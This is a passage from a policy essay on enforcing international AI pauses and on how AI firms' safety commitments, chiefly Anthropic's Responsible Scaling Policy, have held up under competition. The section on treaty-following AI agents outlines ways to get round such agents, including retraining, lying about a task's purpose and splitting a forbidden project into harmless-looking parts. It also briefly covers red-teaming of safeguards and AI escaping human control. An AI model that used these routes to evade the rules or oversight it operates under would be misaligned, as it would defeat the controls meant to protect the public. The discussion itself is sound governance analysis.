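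Gan then replaced the example's mild risks with those of the scenario behind the model, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather stay paused than answer cheating by racing, so its threat to restart is not credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the pact works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The governments most afraid of an AI race have the strongest reason to sign a treaty, but they would need another way to punish cheating, because their threat to race would be the least credible.

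### Denying chips and trade

Scher and colleagues would impose chip export controls on outsiders. The same controls could punish a member that cheats, but only slowly, because the member would still have the chips it already owned. When Gan halved the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, the time it needed to catch up with the leader rose only from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which the follower absorbed the leader's ideas raised that time to 14.9 months, so better security at the leader's laboratories might do more. Chip controls also reduce suppliers' sales and encourage the target to make its own chips.

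General trade sanctions can hurt even countries that make their own chips, and many governments can take part. Yet they have often failed to stop a determined government, and the United States and China would both suffer greatly if they cut off trade with each other. Finke assumes that great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly to protect their reputations, and that material penalties would influence them only slightly. But a good reputation matters less to a country that expects advanced AI to end its dependence on trade.

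Firms may be easier to punish than states. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading countries and companies that would enforce standards separating military AI from civilian AI. A company that refused to comply could lose access to valuable markets. If the cartel controlled enough of the market, that threat would give the company's managers a commercial reason to resist a demand to break the standards.

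Some proposals go further and would let rivals disable chips the cheat already has. Finke describes schemes in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop its use by withholding them. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, calls for a temporary US–Chinese pause on frontier research in *AI 2040: Plan A*, according to Semafor. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. That would remove much of the added computing power that shortens the response time in Gan's model.

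Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt that the victim of a violation would carry out a threat to destroy the violator's data centres. If the United States destroyed Chinese data centres after a Chinese violation, China could destroy American ones in return, and fear of this might stop the United States from acting. With more countries involved, the United States might have to rely on China to destroy Europe's computing if Europe cheated, but China and Europe could race together instead. Automatic retaliation would be more credible than a government's promise to retaliate, but a false alarm could destroy data centres that hospitals and banks rely on.

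### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state would disable a rival's project before it succeeded, rather than retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

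A state might begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems do AI research without people. Governments would discuss such red lines in advance, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would not kill civilians.

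Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend the plan against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that states will want to sabotage a rival close to superintelligence whether or not anybody designs a system for it. They also think sabotage is feasible, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and most laboratories have poor security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotaging weapons programmes: the Allied attacks on Germany's nuclear work in the Second World War, and American cyber operations against North Korea and, with Israel, against Iran.

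It is less clear that sabotage would stop an AI project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can restore a copy of a model saved before an attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay describes, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development on both sides but never halted it.

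Delay could still help enforce a treaty. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months, and an attack every six months destroys two months of work. The project would then take 16 months. The extra four months would be more than enough for a rival that needed two months to restart its own programme. On its own, though, a four-month delay is a small penalty for a government that expects the project to make it dominant.

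In a related objection, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research and reveal its intentions. This is a fair answer if the rival notices in time and is willing to escalate.

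The trigger is another weakness, because AI already does part of the work of AI research and its share grows gradually, so a country could approach full automation without taking an obvious step across the line. MIRI adds that responding once full automation starts may be too late. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies could raise false alarms, for example by mistaking chips bought for a national cloud service for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a real advance, as many American officials did with DeepSeek's model in January 2025.

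Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated AI research would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly what would provoke one, and no rival has tested the threat. But progress in a laboratory is harder to recognise than a cyberattack that blacks out a country.

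A treaty could supply much of what MAIM lacks. MIRI recommends earlier red lines, such as concentrations of computing power, which are easier to observe than automated research. If a treaty banned large unmonitored clusters and inspectors found one, the threat of sabotage would back a rule that both sides had accepted. Hendrycks and Khoja think a treaty would also depend on MAIM, since wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they have some means of stopping violations.

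The risk of war remains. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes would be left, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Covert attacks are less likely to start a war, but they are a poor way to enforce a treaty. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that a victim may not know who is responsible, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the fear of losing a project can be a deterrent no matter who the saboteur is. But under a treaty, the victim also needs to know which rule it has broken and what it must do to make the attacks stop.

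In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney criticised the plan partly because the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, so neither may be able to gain a decisive lead, which would make both sabotage and racing less worthwhile. Other proposals aim to make an attack less attractive without threatening one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies how a leading country might show that it would not use a decisive advantage against its rival, and so avert a preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose making the AI industry more resilient to disruption. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint. Resilience would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also protect a treaty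 member that cheated.

### Leaving lawfully

A government that wants to race may not have to cheat, because most arms control treaties let parties withdraw. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Negotiators therefore usually include an exit clause.

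The standard withdrawal clause in nuclear arms control treaties lets a state leave if the state itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The required notice is three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six months under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty.

The United States used this right to leave the ABM Treaty, which had limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles since 1972. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. He said the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks", and did not accuse Russia of cheating. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, a nuclear treaty that had never taken effect.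 An AI treaty could end the same way if a country outside it began to catch up, even if all its members kept their promises.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It failed over an alleged violation. The United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014, but did not give notice of withdrawal until February 2019 and left that August. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, had many such missiles. The United States tested a ground-launched missile sixteen days after leaving, so it had clearly prepared in advance. In the formula above, *T* runs until somebody responds, and in this case five years passed between the public accusation and the exit.

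North Korea showed how little a notice period can achieve. In March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and said it needed to wait only one more day. Many governments never accepted this as a valid exit. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it disarm. It kept the nuclear facilities and expertise it had built up as a member, as a country leaving an AI treaty would keep its chips and researchers.

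A party can also stop cooperating without leaving. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, after accusing the United States of breaking it. The treaty expired in February 2026, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes.

### What an exit clause does to a refusal

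An exit clause allows people who want a race to argue for lawful withdrawal. If a minister tells a general that a forbidden training run would break the treaty, the general can reply that the government should give notice of withdrawal that afternoon. The minister can then use the treaty as a reason to refuse only until the notice period ends. The clause also makes each government's promise less reassuring to the other, because both know that their rival may be free to race within months.

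Still, many states would refuse to sign a treaty they could not leave. Opinions about the dangers and benefits of AI may change quickly, and a government may worry that a country outside the treaty will overtake it. Finke argues that a government with too little freedom to leave is more likely to break the agreement. Leaving openly is also less dangerous than cheating in secret. If the departing country keeps to the limit until its notice period ends, its rivals can prepare to restart on the same day, and nobody gains a head start.

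Finke recommends a notice period of four months, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in a study he cites. He imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member bound for longer might fall behind. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 12 months' notice, which would protect a minister much better but expose the country to this risk for longer. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

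Negotiators could also restrict when a country may leave. Under the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, a state must give 12 months' notice, and if it is in an armed conflict when that period ends, it remains bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule for AI would stop countries from leaving when military pressure was greatest. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so the rule has never been seriously tested.

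### Deciding when to relax the limits

A treaty also needs a way to end restrictions that are no longer needed. None of the treaties Finke surveyed specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommends an AI agreement lasting five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

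Deferring the conditions is sensible because nobody yet knows how to write good ones. The absence of AI accidents would be easy to check, but accidents under the limit are weak evidence of what would happen without it, and somebody who wanted to keep the limit could stage one. A test of safeguards could mislead too. In one experiment Finke describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no single tester made it produce harmful output in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

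A fixed term makes cheating harder to deter as the end approaches. With *h* = 2, *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.95 as before, a pact of unlimited length deters cheating only if the response comes within 7 months. With a year left, the response must come within 3 months, because cheating puts less future cooperation at risk. With three months left, even a one-month response is too slow. If both governments expect the pact to fail in its final months, they have less reason to keep it in the months before, and in the strict version of the model neither keeps it at all. Finke also points out that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing for a sprint.

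It also matters whether the limits lapse or continue by default. If the agreement ends unless every party votes to extend it, any government that wants to race can end it by voting no. If the limits continue until the parties agree to relax them, a government under pressure to relax them can more easily refuse, because it can say that it needs its rival's consent. But this rule also lets one cautious or obstructive government keep a bad limit in place, so others would want a stronger right to leave.

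### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that governments build compliance into the AI agents they use. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions but refuse any that would break a designated treaty. If a general ordered it to help with a forbidden training run, it would refuse even if the minister supported the order. Nobody present could override the refusal, just as bank staff cannot open Schelling's time-locked vault early.

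According to the article, these agents might make agreements possible where governments will not accept intrusive monitoring. A country could demonstrate how its agents behave without showing a rival everything they do. The agents would also refuse to exploit loopholes, and could help make future promises credible, such as a leading country's promise to share the benefits of AI.

But the rival would have to know which agents the country was really using. As with hidden chips, the country could not prove that it had no unrestricted model elsewhere. A government could also have people do the forbidden work. The proposal focuses on agents used by states and sets aside those of private firms, even though these firms build most frontier AI.

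The agents would have to be hard to fool. Scher and colleagues note that users can still get current models to produce output their developers tried to prevent. A government that owns a model has more ways around a restriction, because it can retrain the model. It could also lie to the agent about what a task was for, or divide a forbidden project among many agents so that each saw only a harmless part.

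Two governments' AI agents might interpret the same treaty clause differently, each favouring the country that trained it. To prevent this, the article suggests that the agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation, or that states write special rules and set up a tribunal to settle disputes. It also proposes that states accept legal responsibility for what these agents do, so that a government could not blame a violation on its software.

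An AI agent built to refuse work the treaty forbids would need to know when its government had lawfully left. If the agent kept refusing until the notice period ended, the period would constrain the government in practice as well as in law. But somebody must be able to update the agent after a lawful exit, and a government that controlled the update could lift the restriction early. A rival would trust the arrangement more if the update also needed the rival's approval, though a government that feared being trapped might then refuse to use such agents for anything important.

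## How well have AI firms' own commitments withstood competition?

With no treaty in force, most promises to restrain frontier AI are ones that companies have made to the public. The fullest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, partly because of what it expected competitors to do, but delayed some of its models anyway later that year.

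### The 2023 promise

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards against theft and misuse. A model that gained certain abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, would need the safeguards of a higher level. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could protect them.

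Even the 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was developing AI recklessly. By 2025 a footnote also covered the more ordinary case of another developer passing a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

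The policy did affect what the company built. To reach the third level, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic later judged that it had managed this alone and at reasonable cost. This is some evidence that a voluntary promise can change what a firm does, but little evidence that a firm would keep a more expensive one.

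Anthropic also changed its rules as they began to constrain it. After the first year, it reported a few shortfalls, including a round of tests completed three days late and some tests that lacked standard techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it applied the third level to a new model, it stopped requiring that level's security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main threat came from large numbers of users gaining access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. This may well be right, but when a company writes the standard it has to meet, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a change fixes a flaw or just makes the standard easier to meet.

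### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 replaced the single set of promises with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. On the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could steal or misuse such a model in a way that made a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic itself planned to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and report on its progress. It could do all of this and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

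Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for stronger models by itself. The research organisation RAND had found that protecting a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

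Two of these problems would exist even without rivals, but competition explains Anthropic's response. Under the old policy, a required safeguard that nobody could build was a reason to stop, possibly for years, and Anthropic was not willing to stop while others continued. It could also have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

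The new policy relies more on publicity. Anthropic sets itself goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an automated method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would do at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Another goal, which it met by April, was only to launch its security research projects.

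Anthropic may still justify a decision by arguing that competitors would create the danger anyway. If it relies partly on this argument when the risk from the industry as a whole is high, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and explain how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members have no financial stake in the company. This is a sensible check on the reasoning behind most competitive demands, but may not be a strong one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

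### Three conditional promises

Appendix A of the policy contains Anthropic's commitments that depend on what its competitors do. The table is based on version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | Evidence that triggers it | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
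| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until it reduces risk at least as much as they do |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

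Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation people usually describe when they argue that competition requires speed. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. An investor who wants a faster release can therefore cite the policy itself, arguing that it does not oblige the company to wait because a rival is close and nobody can be sure that the rival is careful.

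The promise that applies when Anthropic leads is useful against impatience, but it lapses when a competitor catches up, which is when the pressure becomes serious. The promise about careful competitors would suit an assurance game, in which Anthropic would restrain itself if it knew that the others were doing the same. But it depends on "every" competitor being careful, so a single secretive company could keep it from ever applying. Even if Anthropic were 90 percent confident about each of four rivals, it could be only about 66 percent confident about all four, assuming these judgements are independent.

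Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong, whether a model is coming "soon" and whether a lead is significant. The policy attaches no numbers to these words. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in and will have to use its best judgement. Even an honest company's judgement might lean towards the answer that lets it continue.

### Meeting the threshold

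In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under version 3.4 of its policy, it meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects a doubled rate of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to the automation of research, with further acceleration likely to follow. In the policy's example, normal progress multiplies a combined measure of computation and efficiency by 9 in a year. A doubled rate would multiply it by about 81, because two years' progress would happen in one.

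Anthropic had by then revised the definition twice. In April it clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not meet the definition. In July it excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up progress but other factors offset the gain, so the overall pace stays level. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-reinforcing improvement, which a level pace is not, but the change still made the threshold harder to reach.

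The measurements were close to the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

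The announcement came on November 10 in an amendment to the share prospectus. Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated November 9, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

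Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its own plans for this stage were the security research, logs, tests and reports already described. At least one outside reviewer must also examine any significantly redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

The promises to delay in Appendix A had separate conditions. Anthropic expected future models to meet the threshold, so it could perhaps have said that it would "imminently" have a highly capable one. But to trigger a promise, it would also have needed either clear evidence that it led everyone else or strong evidence that every close competitor was careful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote three weeks later that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". On that view the first condition fails,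 and nobody has published evidence that would satisfy the second. Anthropic could therefore pass the most serious threshold in its policy without triggering either promise.

On November 30, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had nevertheless postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The main aims were to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

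The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had restricted its staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both steps, but describes the six weeks as a delay to a release, not to training. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

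These delays were a substantial sacrifice, since six weeks is about half the lead over a competitor three months behind. Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when its new shareholders had strong reasons to want speed. The delays are the best evidence so far that a frontier company will sometimes hold back without being forced to. But Anthropic chose them and can end them, so competitors and customers can't infer from them what it will do next spring. In Fearon's terms, Anthropic sank costs without tying its hands. When Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, version 3.4 was still the latest one listed.

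### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics argue that the 2023 pledge was meant for a time when keeping it would hurt the company, and that Anthropic dropped it as that time approached. People had relied on it in the meantime. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Anyone who took a job or opposed regulation because of the pause pledge has a fair complaint, though not one they could take to court.

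They also doubt that the replacement is worth much. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on AI that improves AI. The delays announced a month later count against the first conclusion, but only slightly if Häggström (2026) is right about their size. Häggström had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near a cliff, and in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* likened the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If vastly more capable systems were six model generations away, six such waits would add up to 12 weeks.

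Anthropic's defenders can reply that it always called the policy a living document, and that it changed the text openly, with reasons, before breaking it. Their most important argument, which Anthropic made in February, is that if one company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its influence, and Anthropic's has been real. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top", and has asked for legislation that would bind every frontier company.

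This is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but every company in the race can use it. If each continues because the others would otherwise set the pace, all of them continue, including any that would rather stop. The argument also depends on how much safer the industry is with Anthropic at the front. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks that Anthropic makes the others race too by racing ahead to set them. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully.

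A lone pause might also show China that the United States is serious about a deal, a benefit that the defence leaves out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly for this reason. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement between the two countries is probably necessary. Nobody knows whether Beijing would see a pause by one American company, or even by all of them, as a sign that the United States is serious.

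In February, Anthropic could have taken a middle course by promising to pause if its competitors did and letting an outside body decide whether they had. Appendix A adopts part of this approach but leaves the decision with the company.

### What other companies promise about their rivals

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. The version of its Preparedness Framework published in April 2025 allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The minimum under this last condition depends on the rival, and if the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard would meet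 it.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether the others did the same, but it did not set conditions like OpenAI's for deciding when other developers had failed to adopt the measures.

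The companies' joint promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 make no exception for cases where rivals are careless. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, and four joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025 that defined what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level.

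On paper, the Seoul commitment is stronger than anything in Anthropic's current policy. Anthropic refuses to follow its own industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment unless the company sets its Seoul threshold at a different level. It can do so, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed below them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, focuses on checking AI development rather than stopping it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. First, a company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that the models do not break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that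 the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent board committee receives reports from everyone else and must ensure that the company acts on them.

The signatories, five leading American developers and Nvidia, agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The layers could catch a company that neglects its own rules. But they set no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could pass every audit while training a model that its competitors would consider reckless.

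Trump said that the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Companies' fear of angering Trump may give some force to the industry accord, which he called "morally binding". But he had dismissed the idea of a slowdown two weeks before signing it, so he might punish a company for an embarrassing accident but probably not for moving too fast.

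| Undertaking | Main promise | What changes if a rival is careless | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | To delay in two scenarios | Neither promise may apply | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | OpenAI may lower them, but not to the rival's level | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Protective measures for models with critical abilities | Google DeepMind may not adopt some of them | Google DeepMind |
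| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Not to develop or deploy above an intolerable level of risk | Nothing | Each company |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | Nothing | Each company, with an outside auditor |

Companies made exceptions for competition in the rules they wrote themselves, but not in their joint promises to governments. The joint promises are firmer in this respect but leave more undefined, which may be why the companies could accept them.

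### How researchers have scored the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani assessed how well 16 companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden White House from 2023 onwards, on matters such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. They scored each company against a detailed rubric, based on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model parameters, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

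A company that scored zero here may have had good security but published nothing about it. Disclosure is still reasonable to score, because a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure a competitor.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and colleagues, assessed the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They measure the quality of the written plans, not whether companies follow them.

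Companies have also missed simpler obligations. xAI had only a draft framework ready for the Paris summit and published the final one in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments.

None of these scores measures what a company does when keeping a promise would hurt its business, and the evidence from individual cases is mixed. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share. Computing power used for safety research was unavailable for products, and OpenAI had no legal duty to provide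 it.

Anthropic kept a costly promise in the same week that it dropped its pause pledge. The Department of War wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to lift its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department, which it said contained similar limits.

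The difference may be due to how much Anthropic stood to lose. Its contract with the Department was worth up to $200 million, a small part of its revenue, and giving in might have lost it the trust of its staff and other customers. If it had paused training for long, it could have lost its whole business. In the earlier worked example, a firm refuses to yield when the expected penalty for yielding is greater than the business it would lose by refusing. Damage to a firm's reputation can be a large enough penalty to make it give up one contract, but perhaps not to make it accept a long pause.

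### What embedded evaluators can see, publish and not stop

Embedded evaluators make it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Johnson also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR generally have less access and more limited rights to publish.

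OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal if the report concerned a model about to go on sale.

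In its first reports from Anthropic, METR used this access to compare the company's public statements with internal data, and concluded that the August risk report had understated how fast progress was accelerating. A competitor reading only the public documents could not have known this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the missing material included forecasts for future models, which were part of the basis for the November announcement. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, and it means that competition limits how much a company can disclose as well as how long it can wait.

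Outside evaluators have less power than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it does. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. If METR thinks a model is too dangerous, it can say so, but the company can go ahead anyway and accept the embarrassment. The company also invited the evaluators in and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, though that would attract suspicion.

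Evaluators may be more useful for what they could tell one company about another. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might be able to confirm to each that the other is taking precautions, without revealing secrets. Anthropic needs this kind of evidence before its promise about careful competitors can apply. But the promise covers every competitor with a highly capable model, so the other leading developers, including the Chinese ones, would also have to let in evaluators whom Anthropic trusted.

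## What changes when a state, and not a firm, makes the commitment?

A company that voluntarily gives evaluators access can later withdraw it. A government can make that access compulsory for every developer on its territory, which no developer can do to its competitors. But a government that breaks a promise seldom faces the kind of penalty it imposes on companies, which makes its commitment weaker in that respect.

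| | A firm | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Who can bind it? | Itself, its contract partners, and any government with power over it | Only itself, by consenting |
| Who can sue or punish it? | Almost nobody for dropping its own policy; partners, regulators and courts for breaking a contract or law | The other parties; an international court only if the state has accepted one |
| How does the commitment end? | Management rewrites a policy; a contract or law ends only on its own terms | The state gives notice, agrees a change with the others, or quietly stops enforcing |
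| What can new leaders do? | Drop a policy, but not a contract or law | Leave a treaty, which applies to them until they do |
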